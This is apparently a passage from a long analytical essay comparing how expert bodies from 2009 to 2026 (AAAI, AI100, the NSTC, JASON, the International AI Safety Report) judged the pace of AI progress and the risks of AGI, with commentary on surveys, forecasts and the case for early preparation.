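A month after the AI100 report, the White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council defined general AI as a future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, and saw "a broad chasm" between that and existing narrow systems. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces the central passage, in which the council wrote that attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow systems had "made little headway over many decades of research". The council also agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away.

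This is as clear an appeal to slow progress as any official body made in these years. The council based its forecast on expert opinion and the record of failed attempts, but these probably amount to little more than one argument, because experts who had watched decades of failure would naturally expect more of it. Those attempts also used particular methods at the scale then feasible. Language models began as narrow systems that predicted the next word in a text, and scaling them up is roughly what produced the general-purpose models of the 2020s.

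The forecast itself has not failed yet. Two decades from 2016 is 2036, and people still disagree about what would count as AGI.

The council concluded that worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. It based this partly on the pace of progress, but it also argued that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The council granted that "prudence dictates some attention" to the more alarming possibilities, in a passage that the Robotics Law Journal (2016) reprinted. MIRI, which had been warning about those possibilities for years, called the result "very promising".

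If the same policies are right either way, it matters much less whether AGI is ten years off or fifty. The council's argument works well for policies like hiring technical staff or testing medical software, but less well for precautions that would be necessary only in the bad case and would take a long time to develop, such as ways of controlling systems more capable than their makers, or agreements between rival governments. Funding long-term research partly answers this objection, as does the council's advice that officials track milestones in AI and ask companies to tell them when one might be near. Monitoring guards against a mistaken forecast, but only if the milestone comes early enough to leave time for a response.

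In its January 2017 report to the Defense Department, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, JASON judged AI and AGI separately and found that they were moving at very different speeds. AI was in the middle of a revolution, and JASON thought that neural networks had "jolted" the field, according to the Federation of American Scientists. AGI was a small research area whose fame was "disproportionate to its size or present level of success", as quoted in ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*. JASON saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI".

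JASON's own account of the previous seven years weakens this reasoning. If the successes of neural networks since 2010 had been unforeseen, then the lack of visible signs in 2009 was poor evidence about what was coming, and there was no good reason to think that a lack of signs in 2017 was much better evidence. JASON also assumed that progress toward AGI would come from the small group of researchers who used that name for their work. It came mostly from neural networks, which JASON had classed as separate from AGI research.

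JASON recommended that the department keep its AGI research modest, because the area was not advancing rapidly, and put more into AI that assists people. This is reasonable for a funder, since money spent on a stalled field may well be wasted. But it does not follow that the department should spend little on preparing for AGI, which is a separate decision with different costs. JASON was more farsighted about ordinary reliability, warning that engineers had no established way to verify how large neural networks would behave, which could be a serious obstacle to using them in weapons.

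According to ITPro's headline, scientists had ruled out a threat to humanity. This went well beyond the report, which found "no present signs" of a revolution and described only the state of research in one year.

### Two British reports that did not

In April 2017 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *Machine Learning*, a report on computers that learn from examples. Its working group looked five to ten years ahead and dealt with systems that perform particular tasks, so it barely covered AGI. The group based no argument on slow progress and, if anything, was impressed by recent advances. It wanted better training in data skills and research on making learning systems more robust and easier to interpret. It opposed a single set of rules for all uses of machine learning, preferring to let each sector handle its own problems.

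A year later a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British Parliament, published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* Its members were politicians, so it was not strictly a scientific body, but it took evidence from many researchers and companies. It distinguished general AI from narrow AI and wrote about the narrow kind. It considered popular depictions of AI "light-years away" from the more mundane reality. This described how far the technology had got. The committee believed that better methods, more data and more computing power had brought AI to a crucial stage, and it did not claim that progress was slow.

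The committee thought that general legislation on AI would be inappropriate "at this stage" and that existing regulators should oversee AI. It also proposed a code of five principles, including that nobody should give AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". Such a principle is equally easy to adopt whether AGI is five or fifty years away, so it doesn't depend on a forecast.

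Neither report is good evidence that British experts were calm about AGI, because both were mainly about narrow systems.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

While the American reports were coming out, Etzioni was publicly arguing against Nick Bostrom about how soon superintelligence might arrive. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, had argued in his book *Superintelligence* that a machine much smarter than people could be catastrophic and that work on controlling it should begin well in advance. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it honors for important contributions to AI, usually over ten years or more. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records the details. The single question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when the fellows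 thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

| Answer | Share of replies | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September as evidence that most experts did not see AI as a threat. He combined the last two groups and, as BioEdge reported, said that 92% of the fellows considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

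Russell had taken part in the poll and was unhappy with how Etzioni used it. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about timing, not danger. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was very worried. Bostrom was very worried too, and he thought the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates. He had explicitly stated in his book that his argument did not depend on an imminent breakthrough. Dafoe and Russell wrote that Etzioni could just as fairly have announced that 75% of experts considered superintelligence inevitable.

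They also asked whether people should ignore a catastrophic risk merely because it is more than 25 years away, and noted that nobody reasons that way about climate change. They gave the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on September 11, 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

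Dafoe and Russell were plainly right on their main point, that a question about when something will happen can't establish whether it will be dangerous. Some of their other arguments are weaker. Climate scientists in 2016 could measure warming as it happened and agreed on its cause, whereas nobody could measure an approach to superintelligence. The Rutherford story shows that an eminent expert can be proved wrong overnight, but not how often that happens. There are also examples of the opposite error, such as the physicists who expected fusion power within a few decades, which still hasn't arrived. Dafoe and Russell also relied on a survey by Bostrom in which more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly. They described it as a survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers, but only 29 of the hundred had answered, and "badly" covered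 anything from a net loss to extinction.

Etzioni answered on November 2. He apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and maintained that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data. He thought the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and that the White House report had eased this concern somewhat. He wrote that "time will tell" about the remaining disagreements.

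His data provided some evidence about timing, since none of the eighty senior researchers chose the next ten years. But the survey made each of them pick one period and gave them no way to express a probability. If every fellow had thought there was a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years, each would still have ticked "more than 25 years", and the published result would have been 100% beyond the horizon. The poll therefore can't show whether the fellows were nearly certain that superintelligence was more than 25 years away or saw a substantial risk of it arriving sooner.

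Etzioni also changed the question when he later described it to *Scientific American*. He said he had asked when a computer would be as smart as people in the broad sense, and cited the result as support for human-level AI being at least 25 years away. But the fellows had been thinking about something much smarter than the best human minds, which could arrive years after human-level AI.

Etzioni did have better evidence that AI was limited in 2016. His institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test, and more than 780 teams had worked on it for months. None scored above 60%, even on the multiple-choice questions. Etzioni called this measurement a realistic assessment of "where we are today", but it didn't show how fast AI was improving. In 2019 a program from his own institute scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions that had no diagrams.

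### "Imminent" and "foreseeable"

Russell could agree with the AI100 panel that AI was not an imminent threat because "imminent" has no fixed time frame, so making the claim commits a person to little. *MIT Technology Review* took the word to mean within the next decade or so, and someone else might take it to mean within the next year.

Saying that the danger is not imminent means that it probably won't arrive within the period the speaker has in mind. But the decision to prepare depends on the chance that it arrives within the time needed to prepare. If preparing takes longer than the speaker's period, the statement doesn't cover cases in which the danger comes after that period but before anyone is ready.

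Two experts might agree that the chance of a disaster within five years is 1% but disagree about the following twenty years, with the first adding another 1% and the second another 24%. If preparation takes 25 years, the first sees a 2% chance that work begun today would finish too late, and the second sees a 25% chance. They should give a government very different advice, yet both could honestly sign the panel's sentence.

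"Foreseeable" is a bigger problem because it has two meanings. Etzioni used it to mean a length of time, 25 years. In that sense, the poll doesn't show whether there was time to prepare, because "more than 25 years" could mean 26 or 260. If preparation took 30 years and superintelligence arrived in 26, preparation would have had to start four years before the poll.

"Foreseeable" can also refer to what people are able to predict. In that sense, "beyond the foreseeable horizon" is an admission of ignorance, although it sounds reassuring. A driver in fog who can see fifty meters of empty road doesn't know whether the road is empty after that, so poor visibility is a reason to drive slowly enough to stop within fifty meters.

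In December 2014, almost two years before the AI100 report, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* had already set out the case for preparing early. Its two writers expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, and did not believe that AI generally progressed exponentially. They still wanted research to begin, because they thought making such systems safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination. That estimate can be doubted, since it was as much a guess as any date for AGI. But the time needed for safety work was the right thing to debate, and a panel that disagreed could have offered its own estimate.

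When *Scientific American* asked Etzioni about the experts in his poll, he replied, "Could they be wrong? Yes." He then asked whom people would rather trust, those with "their hands on the pulse or Hollywood". His question left out people, including Russell, who trusted the experts' dates and still wanted to prepare. Etzioni was closer to this group on practical measures than his answer suggested. In the same interview, he proposed "AI guardians", programs that would monitor other AI systems and check that they stayed within the law, and said that his institute had already asked researchers to start building them.

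## How did the judgments change between 2021 and 2026?

Between 2021 and 2026, scientific bodies became much more worried about AI, though they were no more certain how fast it would advance. In 2021 Stanford's AI100 panel thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was far off, and worried mainly about harms from systems already in use. By 2026 two international panels considered the future pace of progress uncertain and warned governments about the risks of waiting until it became clear. Many researchers still doubted that existing methods would lead to AGI, but the panels generally no longer treated those doubts as reassuring.

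### Harms that needed no forecast

AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* came out in September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT. Its 17 writers were led by Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University. They considered the whole world, not just North American cities, and answered questions that later panels are also meant to answer.

One of these questions asked for "the most pressing dangers of AI". The panel's summary starts with "techno-solutionism", which means seeing AI as a cure for everything "when it is merely a tool". People were accepting automated decisions as objective even when the systems had learned from biased or discriminatory past decisions. AI was also helping to spread disinformation, which could make it a threat to democracy and "a tool for fascism". Errors in the algorithms that helped decide who received organs and vaccines could kill people.

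This is much darker than anything the 2016 panel wrote, even though the 2021 panel expected less of the technology in several areas. The 2021 panel could worry more while expecting less because every harm it listed came from systems people were already using, and a panel can object to a biased sentencing program without a view on the pace of progress. So scientific bodies don't always worry in proportion to how fast they think AI is progressing.

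The summary of dangers does not mention loss of control. The wording of the question may partly explain this, because "pressing", like the 2016 panel's "imminent", excludes distant dangers, even those that take a long time to prepare for. The committee that set the questions had also prepared for the study with two workshops, one on using AI to predict people's behavior and one on using it in care. Both subjects draw attention to the present.

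The panel discussed a closely related problem as a research challenge, but did not include it in its list of dangers. It thought that perhaps the most inspiring goal in the field was to build machines whose decisions are "aligned with fluid and complex human values and preferences". It warned that too much attention to benchmarks could lead researchers away from this goal, and cited work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on how paying people for the measurable part of a job can make them neglect the rest. The panel was writing about researchers, but a machine that learns to maximize a measurable target can go wrong in much the same way.

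### "Still far from" general AI

The panel wrote that the field was "still far from producing fully general AI systems", but it also described important progress on three abilities. Systems could now learn from raw text without people labeling it. A single system could learn to solve problems in many different areas without extensive retraining for each. Systems were also getting better at applying what they had learned in one task to another.

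The 2021 panel did considerably better than the 2016 panel, which had expected ever more applications built for one purpose. It described the advances that led to the general-purpose models of the next few years. But it also predicted that AI would probably remain "very far from human abilities" unless it was more closely connected to the physical world. That prediction has held up for robots but was wrong about much intellectual work, since models without bodies can now write software and prove theorems.

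The panel was less perceptive about methods. One of its standing questions was whether to build human knowledge into AI systems or let general methods learn from data. During the 2010s, more data and faster processors had allowed deep learning to beat hand-designed methods. The panel thought that these general methods were now "running into limits", including the supply of data, computing power and a poor grasp of meaning. It wrote that "the recent dominance of deep learning may be coming to an end", but deep learning became far more dominant.

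The panel knew of the evidence on the other side. In AI100's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?*, which is the report's chapter on open research problems, it cited studies showing that performance follows a power law as models and their training data grow. For a language model, this means that the error in predicting text falls with computing power roughly as

*E* = *aC*^(−*b*)

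where *E* is the error, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. One of the studies the panel cited, by researchers at OpenAI, put *b* at about 0.05. Ten times the computing power then lowers the error by about 11%, and a hundred times lowers it by about 21%.

Optimists and skeptics can both find support in that curve. The improvement never stops, but each further step takes ten times the resources of the one before. The curve describes only how well a model predicts text, and nobody knew how to infer useful abilities from that. Someone who knew in 2021 that the error would fall by another fifth could not have worked out whether the resulting model could pass a law exam.

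The panel had reason to doubt that scaling would be enough. It thought robust generality would probably require combining logic and statistics, and many researchers agreed. But it had much less reason to think scaling was near its limits, because the published curves showed no sign of leveling off yet. The language model GPT-3 had been released in 2020, and the panel itself wrote that such models could often produce passages that readers could not tell from human writing.

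### What the panel corrected in the 2016 report

The 2021 report ends with comments on particular passages of the 2016 one. These comments show what the panel thought the earlier experts had got wrong. Scientific bodies seldom review their predecessors' predictions so openly.

| Subject in the 2016 report | The 2021 panel's comment |
|---|---|
| Self-driving transport will soon be commonplace | The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a member of the 2016 panel, expects driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest cities no earlier than 2028 |
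| The change to self-driving cars will be sudden | It will be more like the gradual switch to flat-screen TVs than the rapid switch to smartphones |
| AI could replace many workers | The concern was premature, though it still deserves attention |
| Deep learning is making "inroads" into language | These inroads became some of the most dramatic advances in AI |
| Governments should remove impediments to AI | The 2021 panel gave this much less attention and was more supportive of oversight |

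Most of the table's comments on pace lower expectations. The panel had just seen a confident forecast about cars fail, and it noted that people tend to overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. It wrote that large-scale economic disruption would probably take many years, "if it happens at all".

The lesson about cars was sound, but it didn't apply to every technology. A chatbot that answers 90% of questions well is already useful, even though a car that handles 99% of situations is still too dangerous to leave without a driver. The 2021 panel itself pointed out that progress in language had gone faster than the 2016 panel expected. But it had recently seen experts expect too much, and this probably made it too cautious in what it expected from the next technology.

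### Mathematical discovery

In 1988 the computer scientist Raj Reddy proposed a list of grand challenges for AI. By 2021, according to AI100, researchers had wholly or largely met several of them, including a world-champion chess machine and a telephone that translates. The challenge of mathematical discovery had not been met. The panel said computers could check proofs and search for some by brute force, but could not yet come up with an interesting new conjecture and prove it in a way people understand.

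It also listed a more precise challenge, to build a system that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The system would have the same time limit as the students and would have to produce proofs that a computer could check within ten minutes.

Systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026). They did not follow the challenge's exact rules, because they wrote their solutions in ordinary language for people to grade, but they were plainly good enough at mathematics to win.

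Research mathematics followed within about a year. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve a basic problem in logic. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and other researchers posted simpler versions within days. Lance Fortnow, who had told David McAllester in 2009 that people think in ways computers never can, wrote about the refutation on his blog. In November an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, and experts worked through and understood the proof. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved the same month, also with the help of AI.

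These results clearly meet the part of the panel's description about proofs that people understand. It is harder to judge from them whether AI can invent interesting conjectures, because people had posed all three problems long before. The panel was right that the challenge was open in 2021, and it gave no date for meeting it, so it made no prediction that could fail. But five years was a very short time for AI to go from this position to the Riemann hypothesis.

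The panel had expected progress to come from combining statistical learning with logic, and several of the new proofs support this, since they relied on software that checks each logical step. The panel was wrong mainly in thinking that this combination would require deep learning to play a smaller role.

### AAAI asks its community about scaling

In March 2025, sixteen years after the Asilomar meeting, AAAI published another report on the future of its field. AAAI's outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, led the work, which covered 17 topics, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). The report covers AGI in one chapter and ethics and safety in another (AAAI, 2025).

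The panel's 24 experienced researchers worked from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2025. They also surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% worked in academia and 53% were in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. On the question that drew the most attention, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI, according to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*.

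If the participants had been a random sample of AI researchers, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, but who took part matters more. At most a third worked outside academia, and the people who knew most about the latest scaling results worked at a few companies. Those people also had a financial interest in believing that scaling would work, so including more of them would not necessarily have made the survey more accurate.

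The wording can also be read in different ways. TechSpot describes the item as being about more computing power and data for current models, which is narrower than "current AI approaches". Companies had recently begun to train models to reason through a problem in many small steps before answering, and participants might have disagreed about whether this was a current approach or a new one. If it was new, scaling alone could fail and AI could still advance very quickly.

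The 76% is evidence that most of these researchers thought AGI would need new ideas, which is a reason to expect it somewhat later than if bigger models were enough. But the item included no date and didn't cover how soon the new ideas might come. Suppose a researcher sees a 15% chance that scaling alone produces AGI within fifteen years, and a 25% chance that some new method does so if scaling fails. This researcher would answer "unlikely" to the question about scaling, but would put the total chance of AGI within fifteen years at 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.25, or about 36%.

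The need for a new idea might also make AGI harder to see coming. Outsiders can watch companies spend years and billions of dollars building data centers, but no one can tell when a new idea will come. So a person who is confident that scaling will fail should expect AGI later on average, but with less warning.

The survey result also doesn't measure how dangerous AI would be, because an AI system could help someone break into a hospital's computers without matching people at most cognitive tasks. The participants did care about risk, since 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

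Stuart Russell, who contributed to the report, held both views. He criticized the vast investment in scaling, according to TechSpot, and he remained one of the best-known advocates of preparing for AGI. In 2016 he objected when Oren Etzioni treated distant dates as evidence of safety. The same objection applies to treating the 76% as evidence of safety.

### From one forecast to a range

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published by Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues in January 2025, stated that general-purpose AI could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years. It projected that, if recent trends continued, developers would be training some models with about 100 times the computing power of the largest 2023 models by the end of 2026, and 10,000 times by 2030. The report also discussed what could prevent this growth, including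 shortages of data, chips, money and electricity.

AI100 had listed several of these obstacles in 2021 and taken them as a sign that an era might be ending. Bengio and his colleagues took them as a reason for uncertainty. That is a better use of the evidence, because companies that run into a shortage usually look for a way around it, and nobody can be sure in advance whether they will succeed.

The 2025 edition likewise reported disagreement about loss of control. Some experts thought it implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group thought it had a modest probability but deserved attention because it would be so severe. In 2009 the chairs of the AAAI panel had reduced a similar disagreement to "overall skepticism". A description of the disagreement is more useful to a government, because a policy that makes sense at a 5% risk may make sense even if most experts think the risk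 is lower.

The writers finished the report's text on December 5, 2024. Later that month, before the report was printed, OpenAI announced test results for a new reasoning model called o3. Bengio added a note to the report saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach.

The team then decided that one report a year was not enough, and issued two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025. In October they attributed most of the recent gains to new training techniques and to models that spend longer reasoning, more than to larger models. In November they reported that safeguards had improved, but that skilled attackers could still often get past them. The October finding did not fully support either side of the debate about scaling, because progress had continued even though making models bigger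 was no longer its main source.

By the second edition in February 2026, Bengio was describing a "very significant jump" in reasoning, The Guardian reported. The report called AI's abilities "jagged" because a system could excel at one task and do poorly at another that looked easier. It noted that AI still made false statements and could not carry out long projects by itself. The report still held that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate dramatically.

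If the cited trend continued, AI systems would complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030. By December 2026, agents were already often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress was probably faster than the trend. The projected range had included the possibility of such acceleration.

The range is also so wide that almost any outcome fits it. It is useful only if it comes with probabilities or an explanation of what governments should do in each case. Without these, ministers can cite whichever end supports what they already want, such as the slow end to justify doing nothing or the fast end to justify emergency powers.

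The 2026 edition gives an example of acting on a possibility. In 2025, tests at several companies could not rule out that new models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The companies added safeguards without waiting for proof because the potential harm was severe and the safeguards had to be in place before release.

The United Nations panel, whose preliminary report came out in July 2026, relied on measurements showing that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. A country might need three years to write and pass a law. Over that time, even if the trend doesn't change, doubling every four months leads to tasks more than 14 times as long as doubling every seven months does.

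The panel's warning that evidence may come too late to use applies most strongly to preparations that take a long time and are useful however fast AI advances. A government can respond quickly to a flood of fake images by changing how it enforces existing laws, but training several hundred people to test advanced AI systems takes more than a few weeks.

### AI100 in 2026

The third AI100 report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on November 10, 2026. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a panel of 12 led by Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford. One member, Toby Walsh, had also served on the 2021 panel. The panel wrote, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it".

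The 2026 panel's conclusions, which Smith lists, include that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". This is a change from 2009 and 2016, when the panels contrasted their findings with popular fantasies about AI. The 2026 panel named cybersecurity as a major area of risk, partly because powerful AI systems might themselves cause harm there. It also found that military AI had gone from speculation to a transformative force in active wars, and that people could no longer assume that photographs and recordings were genuine.

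The new panel wrote that existing ethical concerns needed "ever more attention", and that the public had had little say in how companies develop and use AI. The 2021 panel's worries about bias and transparency therefore remained, alongside others that its summary of dangers had omitted.

The panel called the pace of progress over the past five years unprecedented. It said AI was transforming fields that people had believed to be beyond its reach, including mathematics and software development. But it thought that scaling, which had produced the main advances, was running into shortages of data and computing power. According to Constantin, the panel expected the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

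In both 2021 and 2026, an AI100 panel concluded that the leading method was running into limits on data and computing power. The years after the first warning were the method's most productive yet. The second warning could still be right, because a tenfold increase in computing power is much harder to afford when a company is already spending billions of dollars. But OpenAI's records, published twelve days after the 2026 report, suggested that the training of its base models was improving faster that year.

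Benjamin Todd gives another reason for caution in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In March 2025, the month of AAAI's report, he had argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: training larger models, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), giving models more time to think, and building them into agents. In October 2026 he found that all four were still working. He was assessing his own forecast, but he also admitted that he had underestimated what AI would be able to do. Whether or not people are right about the limits of one method, they can still underestimate the field because other methods are improving at the same time.

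The 2026 panel had doubts about scaling, but it treated the future rate of progress as unpredictable rather than forecasting that it would be slow. It wrote that if the current pace is sustained, people should expect the next five years to surprise them "just as much". But forecasters who know that they have repeatedly guessed too low should raise their guesses until they are as likely to be too high as too low. After that, they can expect to be surprised, but not in any particular direction. So the panel's remark makes most sense as a warning that the range of plausible outcomes is very wide.

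The panel found that AI's economic effects were much less impressive than its technical ones. It wrote that AI was "not yet paying its way", because the enormous investment had not shown up in economic statistics or in companies' returns. The 2021 panel had also found no large effects on the economy as a whole. If returns stay low, investors may stop paying for ever larger data centers, which could slow progress more abruptly than any technical limit. A slowdown would do little about the harms that existing models can cause.

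### Have doubts about scaling replaced slow progress?

In 2009 AI researchers found their field's progress disappointing and saw no urgency. In 2025 most respondents to AAAI's survey thought current methods would not lead to AGI. Both groups judged the distance to AGI from the weaknesses of the methods they knew, and a listener could easily conclude from either judgment that preparations could wait.

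The 2021 AI100 report comes closest to repeating the earlier pattern. It said that deep learning might be losing its dominance and that general AI was far off, and its summary of dangers left out loss of control. But it never gave the limits of deep learning as a reason to worry less. A simpler explanation for the omission is that the summary answered a question about "pressing" dangers.

The later reports fit the comparison badly, because doubts about scaling do not seem to have reassured experts. The 2026 AI100 panel expressed such doubts prominently but warned about emerging risks in the same list of conclusions. Bengio and his colleagues discussed the same shortages of data and power and still thought dramatic acceleration was plausible. Russell had doubts about scaling and wanted more work on safety.

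Part of the reason is that the doubts are now narrower. The researchers of 2009 were disappointed with their whole field's progress, whereas a researcher who doubts scaling today may think the field is moving extremely fast and only expect it to change direction. Many of the dangers also depend less on AGI than they did. An attack on a power station would be just as harmful if the model behind it never learned to do anything else, so doubting that scaling leads to AGI is little reason to worry less about such an attack.

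The claim that scaling is running out is also easier to test than a sense that progress is disappointing. Researchers can estimate how much good text remains for training, what the next tenfold increase in computing power would cost, and whether larger models still improve as the power law predicts. If the doubts about scaling are mistaken, these measurements should show it within a few years. The 2009 panel had no comparable measurements to show that its disappointment was a poor guide.

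Doubts about scaling could still do harm outside the panels. A government official who hears only that three-quarters of AI researchers think current methods won't produce AGI might postpone work on controlling very capable systems, which takes longest. In AAAI's survey, 70% of researchers opposed stopping AGI research until people have a way to fully control the resulting systems. Some may have opposed a halt for a similar reason, because they thought AGI was too far away to justify one. Others may have thought a halt would be unworkable, or would stop the research needed to make AI safe. The percentages don't show how many held each view.

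## Was slow progress the real reason for the reassurance?

Slow progress was a reason for the reassurance, but probably not the main one. Experts also thought that nobody knew how to get from existing AI to general AI, and some still thought so after the field sped up.

### Five kinds of reason

Slow progress was one of five kinds of reasons the scientific bodies had for not worrying much about AGI. They also doubted the mechanism, because they saw no route from narrow programs to general ones, or no reason for machines to have goals of their own. The other reasons were that AGI seemed far away, that present harms seemed more pressing, and that they thought public alarm could hold the field back or cost it money.

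The table covers the five reports that played down the dangers of AGI or left them out. "Stated" means the body or its members gave the reason themselves. "Inferred" means the reason fits what they wrote, but they never cited it as grounds for worrying less.

| Report | Slow pace | Doubt about the mechanism | Distance in time | Present harms more pressing | Public alarm or lost funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
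| AAAI, 2009 | Stated | Stated, to the press | Stated, to the press | Stated | Inferred |
| AI100, 2016 | None found | Stated | Stated | Inferred | Stated |
| NSTC, 2016 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | None found |
| JASON, 2017 | Stated | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | None found |
| AI100, 2021 | None found | Inferred | Inferred | Stated | None found |

Distance in time appears in every row, but a claim that AGI is decades away needs support, which is usually slow progress or the lack of a route. Present harms are a reason to spend attention elsewhere, and fear of public alarm is a motive for sounding calm, but neither is evidence that a later danger is small. So the main question is whether the experts relied more on the pace of progress or on doubts about the mechanism.

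The AAAI panel's interim report gave no reason for doubting an intelligence explosion, but panel members offered one when they presented their findings in Pasadena. Campbell (2009) reported in the *New Scientist* article *Smart machines* that the members unanimously agreed human-level AI was possible in principle, though their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Most doubted that an explosion would happen in the foreseeable future, "given the lack of projects today" that could lead to self-improving systems. One member, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, added that much AI research was aimed at "idiot-savants", systems that do one narrow thing well.

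This argument concerns what researchers were trying to build, not how fast they were succeeding. It is reasonable for predicting the next few years but weak after that, because anyone can start a new project. The founders of DeepMind set out to build general AI in 2010, the year after the panel met.

Slow progress is often hard to separate from doubts about the methods. When the NSTC wrote that attempts to reach general AI had made "little headway", it was describing slow progress and also suggesting that the approach was wrong. But the AI100 panel of 2016 was reassured even though it thought the field was accelerating, so a body could be reassured without seeing slow progress. Slow progress also didn't lead every expert to discount a breakthrough. Itamar Arel and David McAllester had seen the same slow progress as everyone else and still thought one might come fairly soon.

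It is fair to object that the 2016 panel saw fast progress only in narrow AI, and that progress toward general AI still seemed to be at a standstill. But saying that there was no progress toward general AI is nearly the same as saying that there was no known route to it, and that would have held however fast the rest of the field moved.

### Members who became more worried

If the experts were calm because progress was slow, they should have become less calm when it sped up. Bart Selman, the 2009 panel's co-chair, is the best example of this. In slides from about 2014, he described a change of sentiment among "a good fraction of AI researchers" and attributed it mainly to machine perception "starting to work (finally!)" after more than fifty years.

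Selman explained that this mattered so much because researchers had spent decades on methods for reasoning, planning and making decisions, assuming that the necessary information about the world would somehow be provided. But robots could not really see or hear. Even Stanley, Sebastian Thrun's self-driving car of 2005, "drove around 'blind'". Once perception worked, engineers could connect it to the methods they already had, and Selman expected the combination to be a "game changer".

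So the acceleration also showed researchers a route. Selman's change of mind therefore supports both explanations, and his slides can't settle which weighed more.

He acknowledged that the advance "was not anticipated/predicted" by the field. The core ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data before they worked well, and many researchers had given up on them in the meantime. If he was right, the slow progress that disappointed researchers in 2009 was partly due to a shortage of computing power, which was already easing.

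Selman was writing about AI researchers in general, though, not specifically about the panel. He was also explaining the change after it had happened, when it is more comfortable to say that the facts changed than that he and his colleagues had been overconfident.

Selman's worry seems to have kept growing. In March 2023 he signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *The State of AI* (2024), his slides for a May 2024 panel, he wrote of "an incredible acceleration of progress".

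Eric Horvitz, the other co-chair, moved in the same direction. In July 2009 he said that "technologists are replacing religion" and compared their ideas to the Rapture, the belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven, according to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). In early 2017 he and the physicist Lawrence Krauss hosted a workshop in the Arizona desert where experts discussed the worst that AI could do and how to stop it, according to TechCentral's *Scientists gather to plot AI doomsday scenarios* (2017). He later signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), agreeing that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

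*Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) opens with the statement that the next several decades "may well be a turning point for humanity", and compares the possible change to the industrial revolution. Horvitz and two of his three co-authors had sat on the 2009 panel.

The pace of progress was plainly part of Horvitz's concern. In *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024), he wrote that the abilities of neural networks were emerging faster than anyone's understanding of them. When he saw an early version of GPT-4 in August 2022, he thought it important to get permission to show the confidential model to experts in other fields. But some of his concern predated the acceleration. Campbell reported in 2009 that Horvitz was already warning of systems so complex and opaque that their makers would not understand them.

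He also doesn't seem to think present methods are final. In October 2025 he told an audience at MIT that in fifty years people would see today's transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, "as a Franklin stove" (an eighteenth-century iron heater), according to The Tech's *Microsoft Chief Science Officer Dr. Eric Horvitz discusses the promises and perils* (2025).

McAllester and Selman also signed the extinction statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's list. McAllester's signature is weaker evidence of a change of mind, since in 2009 he already expected self-improving machines. Three signatures are also weak evidence of the views of a panel of 25, because people who remain unworried have less reason to sign.

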